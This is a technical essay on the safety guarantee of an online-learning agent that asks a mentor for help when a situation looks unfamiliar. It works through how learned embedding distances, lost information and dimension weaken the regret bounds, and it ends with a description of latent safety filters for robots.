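# Learned embedding distances as a measure of nearness for catastrophe risk

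## What does it mean for similar situations to carry similar risk of catastrophe?

An embedding distance is an estimate of how alike two inputs are, computed with a trained neural network. Part of the network, the encoder, turns each input (a camera image, a medical scan, the state of a robot) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the distance between two embeddings is used as the measure of similarity. In research on safe learning, some theorems guarantee that an agent will avoid disaster, provided that similar situations carry similar risk. If similarity is measured by embedding distance, the guarantee applies only if situations with nearby embeddings do carry similar risk.

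In this work, a catastrophe is an error that nobody can undo or make up for later. It need not be large. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) counts a crashed robotic vehicle and a serious medical error as catastrophes, alongside bioterrorism and loss of control over AI. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) gives a more minor example of an irreversible state, in which a robot arm has pushed an object off a table and cannot get it back without assistance.

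### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees learn by trial and error. Online learning theory studies agents that must act while they learn. In each round, the agent sees a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, and over many rounds it settles on the actions that gave the highest rewards. Theorists measure its performance by regret, the gap between its total reward and what a reference policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation) would have received. The usual goal is for the average regret per round to shrink to zero. An agent can reach that goal after any number of early disasters if later rounds make up for them, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

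*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes the actions beforehand, so any rule that chooses well in one world chooses badly in the world where the actions are swapped. A coin toss fails half the time in both. The agent learns which action was which only after its first move, when it is too late to switch. Avoiding unknown actions doesn't solve the problem either, because the avoided action may be the one that leads to Heaven.

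Theorists have mostly assumed this problem away. Some models return the agent to the start at regular intervals, and others assume that every state is reachable from every other. A less obvious approach is to compare the agent only with what is still attainable from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has entered Hell then counts as a success, since all its actions from then on are equally good. In a smaller body of work, the agent instead starts with prior knowledge, such as a policy its designers know to be safe. But a surgical robot cannot be reset after a mistake, and safety knowledge written in advance does not cover situations the robot's designers did not foresee.

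### Asking a mentor

The agent can also get the information from someone who already has it. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent either acts for itself in each round or delegates the choice to an advisor. When it delegates, it sees the advisor's action and the state that follows. The scheme assumes a finite number of states, so given enough time the agent can ask about every one.

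Real situations do not repeat exactly; no two X-rays, for example, match pixel for pixel. An agent that trusted advice only in the exact situation where it received it would therefore have to keep asking forever. It would be safe, but it would only pass along the supervisor's decisions. An agent that stopped asking would face the Heaven or Hell problem again. Help is therefore useful only to an agent that can tell familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, so that it can reuse old advice where it still applies and ask for help otherwise.

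Plaut, Zhu and Russell build their model around that ability and call the supervisor a mentor. At each time step t, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor. A function μₜ(x, y) gives the probability that action y in situation x avoids catastrophe at that step, assuming that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of these probabilities over all steps. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step therefore has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a thousand steps.

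The agent never observes μₜ. This is realistic, since in practice we can see whether a crash happened but not how probable it was. The agent learns only which action the mentor would take. The mentor may be imperfect, and the agent's task is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does while asking for help less and less often.

### Distance and local generalization

The model needs a metric to make "familiar" precise. A metric is a rule that assigns a distance to every pair of points. Different points must be a positive distance apart, the distance must be the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point must never be shorter than the direct route. Euclidean distance, the standard choice for lists of numbers, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding coordinates.

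The other ingredient is a limit on how fast risk can change as one moves through the space. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest change in its value per unit of distance between its inputs. The formula appears in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026), among many other places:

Lip(u) = sup |u(x) − u(y)| / |x − y|

Here "sup" means the least upper bound, roughly the largest value, over all pairs of different points x and y. If u is the altitude on a mountain path and distance is measured along the map, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest gradient anywhere on the path. A function with constant 0.1 can change by at most 0.1 between points one unit apart, and by at most 0.01 between points a tenth of a unit apart. A function with a sudden jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two points on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together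 while their values still differ by about the size of the jump.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell do not assume directly that risk is Lipschitz. Their assumption, local generalization, concerns what happens when the agent borrows advice. There must be some number L > 0 such that, for all situations x and x′ and all time steps t,

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Term by term:

- x is the situation the agent is in now, and x′ is another situation, typically one where the agent has already asked.
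- πᵐ is the mentor's policy, so πᵐ(x) is what the mentor would do here and πᵐ(x′) is what the mentor did there.
- μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes the right action for x, "right" meaning the mentor's.
- μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′)) is the chance if the agent is in x but takes the action it learned in x′.
- ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two situations.

Using the mentor's action from a nearby situation raises the risk of catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. For example, if a mentor has said that it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location.

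Both terms on the left side of the inequality use the same x, so it compares two actions in one situation, not the risk of two situations. If the mentor would do the same thing in x and x′, the left side is zero, even if one situation is much more dangerous than the other. The inequality constrains the distance between x and x′ only when the mentor would act differently in them. If taking the mentor's action for x′ in x would lower the probability of survival by c, the two situations must be at least c/L apart.

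"Similar situations carry similar risk" is a slightly stronger condition than the guarantee needs. If the risk of every action is Lipschitz with constant L, and the mentor always picks the safest action, then local generalization holds with constant 2L. The action the mentor picks in x′ is at most L‖x − x′‖ less safe in x than in x′. In x′ it is at least as safe as the action the mentor would pick in x, because it is the safest one available. The safety of that second action differs between x′ and x by at most another L‖x − x′‖. In x, the mentor's action from x′ is therefore at most 2L‖x − x′‖ less safe than the action the mentor would pick there.

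### The ask-for-help algorithm

The algorithm itself is short. It combines an ordinary online learner, which would do well if catastrophe were impossible, with a check on familiarity. The agent keeps a memory of situations in which it asked because nothing familiar was near, together with the mentor's answers. At each time step:

1. The agent observes the current situation.
2. The default learner proposes an action.
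3. The agent looks through its memory, but only at situations where the mentor chose that same action, and finds the nearest one.
4. If the nearest one lies farther away than a fixed familiarity threshold, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the new pair to its memory.
5. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action.

The memory starts empty, and the distance to an empty set counts as infinite, so the agent always asks at the first step.

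In the 2025 conference paper, the default learner is a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm that keeps a weight on each candidate policy. It reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor and draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights. Hedge needs feedback of its own, so it also occasionally asks the mentor questions at random times, whether or not the situation is familiar. The follow-up paper shows that other learners can replace Hedge if they make few enough errors in the ordinary, catastrophe-free setting.

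To illustrate step 3, suppose that each situation is a spot size, the threshold is 0.5 mm, and the memory holds two cases: the mentor ignored a 2.8 mm spot and ordered a biopsy for a 6 mm one. A new patient has a 3.1 mm spot. If the default learner proposes to ignore it, the nearest ignored spot is 0.3 mm away, so the agent goes ahead. If the learner proposes a biopsy, the nearest biopsied spot is 2.9 mm away, so the agent asks the mentor. The agent checks only whether the mentor took the proposed action in a nearby case, and a nearby case where the mentor did something else is no evidence for that action. This looks backwards to a doctor, because a biopsy seems the more cautious choice, but the agent's rule doesn't take into account how cautious an action is.

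The default learner limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the threshold ε limits how much each difference can reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe. When the agent follows a proposal, some stored x′ with the same action lies within ε of the current situation, so by local generalization the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most Lε below the mentor's. If ε is chosen to suit the length of the run, the agent's total shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking for help both go to zero as the run gets longer. The agent does not need to know L.

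Without local generalization, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor's policy comes from a class that ordinary online learning handles easily. In their counterexample, situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, the mentor takes one action inside a single interval and another action everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's action is fatal. The line is divided into far more sections than the agent will ask questions, but far fewer than there are time steps, and the mentor's special interval is one section chosen at random. The agent will almost certainly never have asked inside that section, but situations will almost certainly fall there, so the agent has to guess where the section is, and a single wrong guess causes a catastrophe.

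Local generalization rules out this trap. Two points on either side of the special section's edge can be arbitrarily close, so using one point's action at the other must add almost no risk of catastrophe, whereas in the counterexample it leads to catastrophe. The assumption is not enough by itself, though. The same authors show that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, agents that ask for help less and less often still fail in the worst case, even with local generalization and a mentor who never causes a catastrophe.

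### The choice of encoding decides whether risk is smooth

Whether local generalization holds depends on both the world and how someone has encoded situations as points. In the X-ray example, suppose the risk of cancer jumps for any spot over 3 mm, and the mentor, knowing this, ignores spots up to 3 mm and orders a biopsy for larger ones. Suppose also, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that ignoring a larger spot lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.3, while an unneeded biopsy does no harm. If the encoding is just the size in millimetres, spots of 2.99 and 3.01 mm are 0.02 apart, so L must be at least 0.3/0.02 = 15. For spots of 2.999 and 3.001 mm, L must be at least 150. No finite L works for every pair. The agent in the earlier illustration, which ignored a 3.1 mm spot because the mentor had ignored one of 2.8 mm, would have made the error that the guarantee should exclude.

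Adding a second coordinate that is 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 10 for larger ones puts spots of 2.99 and 3.01 mm more than 10 units apart, and L = 0.03 is then enough for all pairs. The agent with the 3.1 mm spot now finds no ignored spot nearby and asks, although nothing about the patients has changed. Plaut, Zhu and Russell mean this when they write that a more nuanced encoding would recognize the two spots as "not similar". It also matters that the mentor's advice changes at the same size as the risk. If the mentor had ordered a biopsy for every spot over 2 mm, the jump in risk at 3 mm would have done no harm even under the naive encoding, because the agent would borrow the same action on both sides.

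An obvious worry is that whoever added the second coordinate already knew where the danger began. The authors reply that the agent never has to construct or even see a suitable encoding. It only needs something that returns the distance to the nearest relevant case in memory, which they argue is an easier task. That is true of the algorithm, but the difficulty now lies in computing the distance, because whatever does so must already place the 3.1 mm spot far from the 2.8 mm one. The authors leave open whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure distance in a space where local generalization holds.

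A trained encoder is a natural candidate for measuring how near two situations are, because nobody has to design its coordinates by hand and it accepts raw images. But it also discards information, which is much of the point of using one, so different situations can have the same embedding. The set of all situations that share an embedding is called a fiber. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives a very simple example, in which a state has two coordinates and the encoder keeps only the first. Drawn on a plane, the fibers are vertical lines. The lost information doesn't matter if safety depends only on the first coordinate, but if safety depends on the second, a single fiber can contain both safe and unsafe states.

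For the X-rays, an encoder that kept size and dropped density would give a dense and a faint 3 mm spot the same embedding, so the proviso about equal density is necessary. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that a monitor that judges safety from the embedding will make the same decision about any given action in a safe and an unsafe state if their embeddings are the same. An agent that uses embedding distance to decide when to ask for help has a similar problem, whether the encoder never kept the difference or lost it through feature collapse, in which new inputs are mapped to embeddings that familiar ones already occupy. Two situations with the same embedding are at distance zero, which is below every familiarity threshold, so if the mentor has approved the proposed action in one of them, the agent will take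 it in the other without asking.

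## What must a learned distance get right for the safety guarantee to hold?

The ask-for-help algorithm uses distance only to decide whether the nearest relevant case in memory is close enough to rely on. The proof that the agent's mistakes do little harm uses distance in only one place, so we can fairly easily replace the exact distance with an encoder's and work out how the guarantee changes.

### Where distance enters the proof

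In their 2026 paper, Plaut and colleagues measure safety by additive regret. At each step, one subtracts the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe from the mentor's, and then adds up the differences over the whole run. If the bound on this total is small, the agent is nearly as likely as the mentor to get through the run without a catastrophe. If the bound is 1 or more, it guarantees nothing about the run as a whole, since no probability can fall by more than 1. They prove that

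additive regret ≤ L · ε · R

Here L is the constant from local generalization, ε is the familiarity threshold, and R is an upper limit on the expected number of mistakes. A mistake is a step where the default learner proposes something other than the mentor's action, whether or not harm follows.

The number of mistakes comes from ordinary learning theory. Distance affects only the harm from each mistake, which is at most Lε by local generalization. Steps without a mistake do no harm, so the total harm is at most R times Lε.

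R depends on how often the default learner asks the mentor for feedback, which it does at random moments, about k times in a run of T steps. The learner keeps using a wrong rule until one of these questions reveals the error, so it makes more mistakes when it asks less often. R grows in proportion to T/k, multiplied by a factor for how complicated the mentor's policy might be and, in general, by a logarithm of T.

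Plaut and colleagues then choose ε and k to suit the length of the run. If n is the number of coordinates that describe a situation, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the choices and their results are:

- familiarity threshold: ε = T^(−1/(n+1))
- random questions: k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))
- mistakes: R grows as T^(1/(2n+2))
- additive regret: falls as T^(−1/(2n+2))
- all questions together: grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

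With n = 1, L = 1 and a run of 10⁸ steps, the threshold is 0.0001. The agent asks roughly a million random questions (one step in a hundred) and makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the additive regret, so the total is at most about 0.01. In a run of 10¹² steps, the agent makes about 1,000 mistakes, but each adds at most 0.000001, so the total is at most about 0.001. Longer runs contain more mistakes, and the guarantee holds only because the regret per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises.

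The agent also asks when a situation is unfamiliar. If the learner's proposal then turns out to be right, the new case is more than ε away from every earlier case of that kind with the same action. A bounded region can hold only a limited number of points that are all more than ε apart, roughly (diameter/ε)ⁿ for each action, where the diameter is the largest distance between any two situations in the run. For n = 1 and a diameter of 1, this is about 10,000 questions per action in the run of 10⁸ steps, far fewer than the random questions.

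With the algorithm in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, regret falls a little faster, as T^(−1/(2n+1)), but the number of questions grows a little faster, as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The dimension n enters the exponents in the same way.

### Who supplies the distance?

The agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant case, not the encoding behind it. In the 2026 paper, Plaut and colleagues call whatever supplies that distance a nearest-neighbor distance oracle. In the 2025 paper, they suggest that the score of an out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those it has seen, could serve as this oracle. They also write there that it is enough for some embedding with local generalization to exist.

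The existence of a suitable embedding is a very weak condition, because any description of situations can be turned into one by adding a coordinate for each action, set to 10 if the mentor would take that action and to 0 otherwise. Any two situations in which the mentor would act differently are then more than 10 apart. Borrowing the wrong action can lower a probability by at most 1, so local generalization holds with L = 0.1. This construction works in every environment, including the one in which the 2025 paper proves that agents fail without local generalization. The extra coordinate in the X-ray example is of the same kind.

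Measuring distance in this embedding, however, would require knowing what the mentor would do in situations where nobody has asked the mentor. The existence of a good embedding does not help an agent whose oracle measures distance in a different one.

Plaut and colleagues concede much of this at the end of the 2026 paper. They list the algorithm's reliance on perfectly computed distances as a limitation and compare it to requiring a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they describe as a major open problem.

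Even small underestimates of distance can break the safety guarantee. Suppose the oracle's answers can be too low by some small amount η. The agent may then go ahead without asking when the nearest relevant case is ε + η away, and a mistake can cause a loss of L(ε + η). The designer can make ε as small as the run requires but has no control over η. The possible loss per mistake therefore stops falling at Lη, while the number of mistakes keeps rising with the length of the run. Answers that are too high don't cause this problem, since they only make the agent ask more often.

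### Stretching and shrinking

Neither paper analyzes a trained encoder, and the calculations below do not come from either one. An encoder can make distances too large or too small, and these two errors affect the bound very differently.

If the encoder stretches distances, situations that call for the same action end up far apart. The agent then finds nothing nearby and asks an unnecessary question. This wastes the mentor's time but does not raise the risk, because an agent that asks takes the mentor's action. An encoder that doubles every distance also doubles the diameter of the region the agent has to cover. This multiplies the limit on questions about unfamiliar situations by 2ⁿ for n coordinates, which is a factor of 4 for two coordinates and about a million for twenty. Some stretching is necessary for the guarantee, however. The X-ray encoding became safe when it placed spots of 2.99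 mm and 3.01 mm far apart.

Shrinking distances has the opposite effect. Situations that call for different actions end up close together, so the agent finds a case that looks familiar and follows advice that does not apply. This false familiarity makes mistakes more harmful.

The guarantee can in principle survive a limited amount of shrinking. If the encoder shrinks distances by a factor of at most 10, two embeddings that are ε apart belong to situations at most 10ε apart, so the bound holds with 10L in place of L. The agent does not need the value of L, and the rates stay the same. But the run needed to make up for the shrinking can be impractically long. With n coordinates, the regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over a run of length T, so making up for a factor of 10 takes a run 10^(2n+2) times as long. That is 10,000 times as long for one coordinate and 10⁴² times for twenty.

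When an encoder gives two different situations the same embedding, the learned distance between them is zero. If the mentor would act differently in the two situations, and the difference matters, no finite L is large enough.

### What a fixed loss does to the bound

The bound can be repaired to allow for such losses, at a cost. Let E(x) be the embedding of situation x, and let D be the most that the chance of avoiding catastrophe can fall when the agent borrows the mentor's action from another situation with the same embedding. Assume that for situations with different embeddings the loss can rise above D by at most L per unit of embedding distance:

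μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′)) ≤ L‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ + D

Mootz and colleagues define the fiber defect as how far true safety can fall, within one fiber, below its value at a reference situation. D is related to this defect but concerns only borrowed advice, so it is zero wherever the mentor would do the same thing throughout the fiber, however much the danger varies.

Only one line of the original proof has to change. The limit R on the number of mistakes does not depend on distance, so it stands as long as the default learner itself still works. When the agent goes ahead, the nearest relevant case has an embedding within ε of the current one, and the most a mistake can cost is now Lε + D instead of Lε. Multiplying by the number of mistakes gives

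additive regret ≤ (Lε + D) · R

With the original choices of ε and k, and ignoring logarithms, the first part is L · T^(−1/(2n+2)), which shrinks as runs get longer, and the second is D · T^(1/(2n+2)), which grows.

Take n = 1 and L = 1 again, and let D be 0.001, so that advice borrowed within a fiber lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one in a thousand:

| Run length T | Lε · R | D · R | Bound |
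|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 10⁸ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 10¹² | 0.001 | 1 | 1.001 |

The bound is lowest at 10⁶ steps, where the part due to lost information equals the rest. At 10⁸ steps that part is ten times the rest, and at 10¹² steps the bound guarantees nothing, whereas with a perfect distance it would be 0.001. In any dimension, the lowest value of the bound is 2√(LD), so getting it down to 0.01 with L = 1 would require D to be at most 0.000025.

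Changing ε and k doesn't help in the long run. The threshold ε does not appear in the second part. R is roughly T/k, so the second part is D divided by the fraction of steps at which the agent asks a random question. With D = 0.001, the second part is 0.01 if the agent asks at one step in ten, and 0.1 if it asks at one step in a hundred. The guarantee was supposed to let the agent ask less and less often, but the second part grows without limit as it does.

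The main theorem of the 2026 paper also becomes uninformative once the bound on additive regret reaches 1. Plaut and colleagues show that in an environment with irreversible actions, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times the additive regret. With a regret bound of 1, the theorem only limits the shortfall to T + 1, but the shortfall can never exceed T because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

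### Two corridors with the same embedding

The harm can grow along with its upper bound, though a growing bound alone does not prove that it does. Suppose a robot repeatedly enters one of two corridors, chosen each time by a coin toss. Corridor A has a hole in the floor on the left, so the mentor steers right. Corridor B has the hole on the right, so the mentor steers left. The encoder records the walls and the lighting but not which side the hole is on, so both corridors have the same embedding.

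The robot enters corridor A first. Its memory is empty, so it asks, and it stores "right" with the embedding. It enters corridor B next. If the default learner proposes "right", the robot finds a stored case with that action at distance zero and steers right, toward the hole. If the learner proposes "left", the robot finds no such case, so it asks and stores "left" as well. Both actions then count as familiar at this embedding, so unfamiliarity will never again lead the robot to ask about either corridor.

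With the true distance, this could not keep happening as runs get longer. The two corridors are some positive distance apart when fully described, and a long enough run has a threshold below that distance. The case from A would then be too far away to justify steering right in B. But if the learned distance between the corridors is zero, the case from A stays within the threshold however long the run is.

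The memory now holds two contradictory pieces of advice at the same point. A designer might have the robot ask whenever nearby cases disagree, but this would help only after the robot has asked in both corridors, and it may have fallen into a hole before then. Afterwards it would have to ask in every corridor for as long as it runs.

The number of mistakes the robot makes depends on its default learner's input. If the learner reads the camera image, it can learn to tell the corridors apart, and the bound with D in it applies. If it reads only the embedding, it cannot tell them apart, and its proposals are wrong half the time. The number of mistakes is then about T/2 and does not level off. Over 10,000 corridors, the robot makes about 5,000 wrong turns, while the mentor would have made none. Even if only one in a thousand wrong turns is fatal, the robot has less than a 1% chance of avoiding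 catastrophe.

The proof fails here because the limit R on mistakes requires the learner's policy class to contain a policy that always agrees with the mentor. A policy that takes only embeddings as input must choose the same action in both corridors, and the mentor does not. This happens whenever D is above zero, because D can be above zero only if the mentor acts differently in two situations with the same embedding. So the proof gives the formula (Lε + D)R, with an R that grows slowly, only for an agent whose default learner receives information that the embedding leaves out.

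Mootz and colleagues distinguish information that an encoder drops from information that the observation never contained, and they point out that a second encoder can recover only the first kind. For example, a learner that reads the camera image can find a hole that is visible in the image, but not one that a box hides from the camera.

Exact matches may be rare, since embeddings are lists of continuous values, and Mootz and colleagues note that an image encoder gives every recorded step its own value. But a near match does the same damage until the threshold falls below the distance between the two embeddings. If the corridors' embeddings were 0.01 apart, the threshold T^(−1/(n+1)) would fall below that distance only in runs longer than 100^(n+1) steps, which is 10,000 steps for one coordinate but 10⁴² for twenty. A finite L exists in this case, and the guarantee holds formally, but with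 twenty coordinates no robot will run long enough to benefit from it.

### The pull toward compression

The simplest way to avoid lost distinctions would be to keep everything, for instance by measuring distance directly between images. The number of questions rules this out. With all constants set to one, the agent asks T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions in T steps, and that number gets close to T very quickly as n grows:

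| Coordinates n | Questions in a million steps | Run length at which it asks at one step in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 3 | 178,000 | 10⁸ |
| 20 | 720,000 | 10⁴² |
| 544 | 987,000 | 10¹⁰⁹⁰ |

The last row uses the size of a real embedding. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) presents a latent safety filter, a monitor that judges from an embedding whether a proposed action is safe and overrides it if not. In its simulated-car experiments, the embedding has 512 numbers that the network computes deterministically and 32 that it draws at random. The car has only three coordinates, two for position and one for heading. In a run of a million steps, an agent measuring distance in those three coordinates would ask at about 18% of steps, and one measuring it in the embedding would ask at about 99%. A color image of 128 by 128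 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and at that size the agent would act without asking only about 140 times in a million steps.

With the settings in the 2026 paper, a real agent would ask about as many questions as the table shows, because the default learner asks at random with probability k/T at every step, and k alone accounts for the numbers in the table. Questions about unfamiliar situations add to that total. Other settings would not change much. For the bound on regret to fall with longer runs, ε must fall faster than k/T, but reducing ε raises the limit on questions about unfamiliar situations, which grows as 1/εⁿ. Balancing the two shows that the limit on questions must grow faster than T^(n/(n+1)). For n = 544 and a million steps, T^(n/(n+1)) is about 975,000.

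The limit on questions about unfamiliar situations is also proportional to the diameter raised to the power n, where n is the number of dimensions in the embedding. For the embedding of 544 numbers, doubling the diameter from 1 to 2 multiplies the limit by 2⁵⁴⁴, or about 10¹⁶⁴. The limit is then useless, because an agent can ask at most one question per step.

There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. First, the embeddings that occur in practice may lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than each embedding has numbers, as one would expect when 544 numbers describe a car with three coordinates. Far fewer well-separated cases would then fit, and a designer who knew the surface's dimension could use it to set ε and k. Second, Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded cases at the start, so that its own questions need not cover the whole space. They expect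 this could improve the bounds considerably.

Still, anyone who wants an agent that stops asking questions has a strong reason to use an encoder that outputs few coordinates. The fewer it outputs, the more likely it is that situations calling for different actions will share an embedding. The same loss of information also adds more to the bound when there are fewer coordinates. It adds D · T^(1/(2n+2)) for n coordinates and T steps, and in a run of a million steps the factor multiplying D is about 1.01 for 544 coordinates and 10 for two. An agent with a compact embedding also asks fewer random questions, so its default learner goes uncorrected for longer and has more chances to act on advice that does not apply.

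An experiment in *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned distance can get better at measuring one thing while getting worse at measuring another. The experiment used a simulated car that moves forward at constant speed and can only steer. A user supplies an image of a situation to avoid, and a safety filter judges how close the car is to that situation by comparing the image's embedding with the embedding of the car's current state. The filter first used the raw embeddings of a world model, a network trained to predict how observations change in response to actions. It separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 75.5% (the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe ones). Agrawal and colleagues then trained a small additional network, the projector, to make the similarity between its outputs match how close together the car's positions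 were. Using the projector's outputs raised balanced accuracy to 94.2%.

In that version the filter used the projector's output only to measure similarity and still received the full embedding of the car's current state. When the researchers gave it the projector's output instead, the car stayed out of the forbidden region in 50.4% of test runs, down from 92.4%, although every run began in a state from which it could have stayed safe. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the projector keeping the car's position but discarding other information, such as its heading. Because the car cannot stop, whether a position is dangerous depends on the car's heading. A car just short of an obstacle and facing it needs a different action from one in the same place facing away, but a distance that measures only position is zero between the two states.

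## Where are learned representations already used to judge danger, and what do they gain?

Plaut and colleagues do not test their guarantee with a trained encoder, so evidence that embeddings can indicate error or danger has to come from other work. Some researchers measure how far a new input is from familiar ones, much as the ask-for-help algorithm does. Roboticists more often train another network to estimate from an embedding how safe the state is.

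### Distance as a predictor of error

The closest match to the algorithm's familiarity check comes from statistics. *MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network to estimate mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The network takes a whole dataset of 10 to 500 paired measurements as a single input and outputs one number. It learned from 625,000 artificial datasets whose true mutual information was known.

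They then tested whether distances between the network's embeddings could predict unreliable answers. They computed embeddings for 50,000 of the training datasets and averaged the distance from each test dataset to the ten nearest. They used cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. This average had a rank correlation of about 0.68 with the network's squared error. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that sorting the test datasets by distance also sorts them by error, and 0 would mean no such relation. Distant datasets also had less reliable confidence intervals, although that correlation was only −0.32.

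Two of their findings favor the design of the ask-for-help algorithm. Distance to the nearest examples predicted error better than distance to the center of all the training embeddings, which supports keeping individual cases in memory. Averaging over anywhere from one to ten neighbors gave similar results, so using only the nearest case would have worked about as well.

However, a correlation is much weaker than a guarantee, because some nearby inputs can still have large errors. Gritsai and colleagues also report that distance was least accurate at ranking errors close to the training data, where the distances were all very similar and so were the errors. The familiarity threshold shrinks as runs get longer, so an ask-for-help agent would make its decisions in that region. Errors there were mostly small, which is encouraging, but distance gave little help in finding the large ones. The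 setting also has no risk of catastrophe, since the worst outcome is a wrong statistic about artificial data.

In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) measured embedding distances for two simulated robots controlled from camera images, a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. Zhao made their torsos three to eight times as heavy, which barely shows in any single image. The encoder, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), was trained to predict later embeddings from earlier ones. It took a short series of images as input, so a change in how a robot moved could affect the embedding.

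For the walker, Zhao measured each embedding's distance from the center of the embeddings recorded with a normal body, adjusting for how widely those embeddings spread in each direction. For the cheetah, Zhao modeled how common normal embeddings are in each region of the embedding space. With the alarm set to go off for 5% of normal inputs, both methods flagged more than 95% of the inputs from every heavier body, including bodies at three weights that Zhao had not used to set up the detector.

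Zhao also changed the walker in other ways, and in these tests larger distances went with worse performance:

| Change to the walker | Average distance from the normal center | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Damping doubled | 9.8 | 976 |
| Friction set to 0.2 | 10.0 | 935 |
| Motor gearing set to 0.3 | 16.7 | 63 |
| Torso twice as heavy | 18.7 | 40 |

The encoder placed the two nearly harmless changes close to normal and the two harmful ones far away, although it wasn't trained to predict reward. Four changes to one robot are too few to establish a rule, but a safety guarantee would need this pattern.

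The same encoder was poor at telling abnormal bodies apart. The center for a torso three times the normal weight lay 20.6 from the normal center, but only 5.0 from the center for a torso five times the normal weight. Zhao tried eight methods, including nearest-neighbor distance, to separate the torso weights used to set up the detector from new ones, and none did much better than chance. This would cause trouble for an ask-for-help agent only after its first question. Once it had asked about a torso three times the normal weight, one eight times the normal weight could look familiar, and the agent might reuse the earlier advice. That would be harmless if the mentor would act the same way in both cases.

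Zhao's main conclusion is that a robot can notice a change without knowing how to respond. An agent with a mentor can ask, but a robot on its own needs a safe action to take as well as a way to detect the change.

### How a latent safety filter works

A latent safety filter supplies both. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* presents the basic design and tests it on a robot arm that has to handle an open bag of Skittles, small round candies, without spilling them. It would be very hard to write down in coordinates which positions of a soft bag lead to a spill, but anyone can recognize a spill in a photograph. The researchers built the filter as follows:

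1. They recorded the arm's camera images and actions in 1,300 runs. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, grasped the bag without a spill in 150 and spilled candy in 150.
2. They trained a world model. An existing image encoder turned the images into an embedding z, and a new network learned to predict the next embedding from the current ones and the arm's action.
3. They labeled the images in which candy had visibly spilled.
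4. They trained a margin function ℓ(z), which takes an embedding and should give a positive number if the image is safe and a negative number if it shows a failure.
5. They used the world model to estimate from which states the arm could still avoid a failure.
6. When the filter runs, it predicts the embedding that a proposed action would lead to. If failure would then be unavoidable, or nearly so, it replaces the action with a safer one.

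The fifth step is necessary because a robot can be doomed before anything has visibly gone wrong. If the arm yanks the closed end of the bag upward, the candy will fall out whatever the arm does next, though the image still shows a full bag. The method for finding such states is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. It assigns each state a safety value V:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the predicted next embedding if the robot takes action a. The value V is the lowest margin the robot will ever reach if it always takes the best action available. Suppose the margin is 0.8 now. If the robot goes left, the lowest margin it will reach is −0.5, and if it goes right, the lowest is 0.2. Going right is better, so V is 0.2. If going right also led to a negative margin, V would be negative, and the robot would be unable to avoid failure even though its present margin is 0.8.

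An exact solution would require a table of values for every possible embedding, which is out of the question for embeddings with hundreds of numbers. The researchers therefore approximate V by trial and error inside the world model, so the practice runs spill no real candy. To make this training settle on a single answer, they use a slightly different equation with a discount factor γ just below 1:

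V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Training also produces a safety policy, which picks the action with the highest value. The filter switches to this policy whenever the proposed action would lead to a value at or below a small positive threshold.

A simulated test with toy blocks shows the difference between the margin and the value. A robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one unsafe run, the safety value was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the margin function registered a failure at step 28, when they had fallen over.

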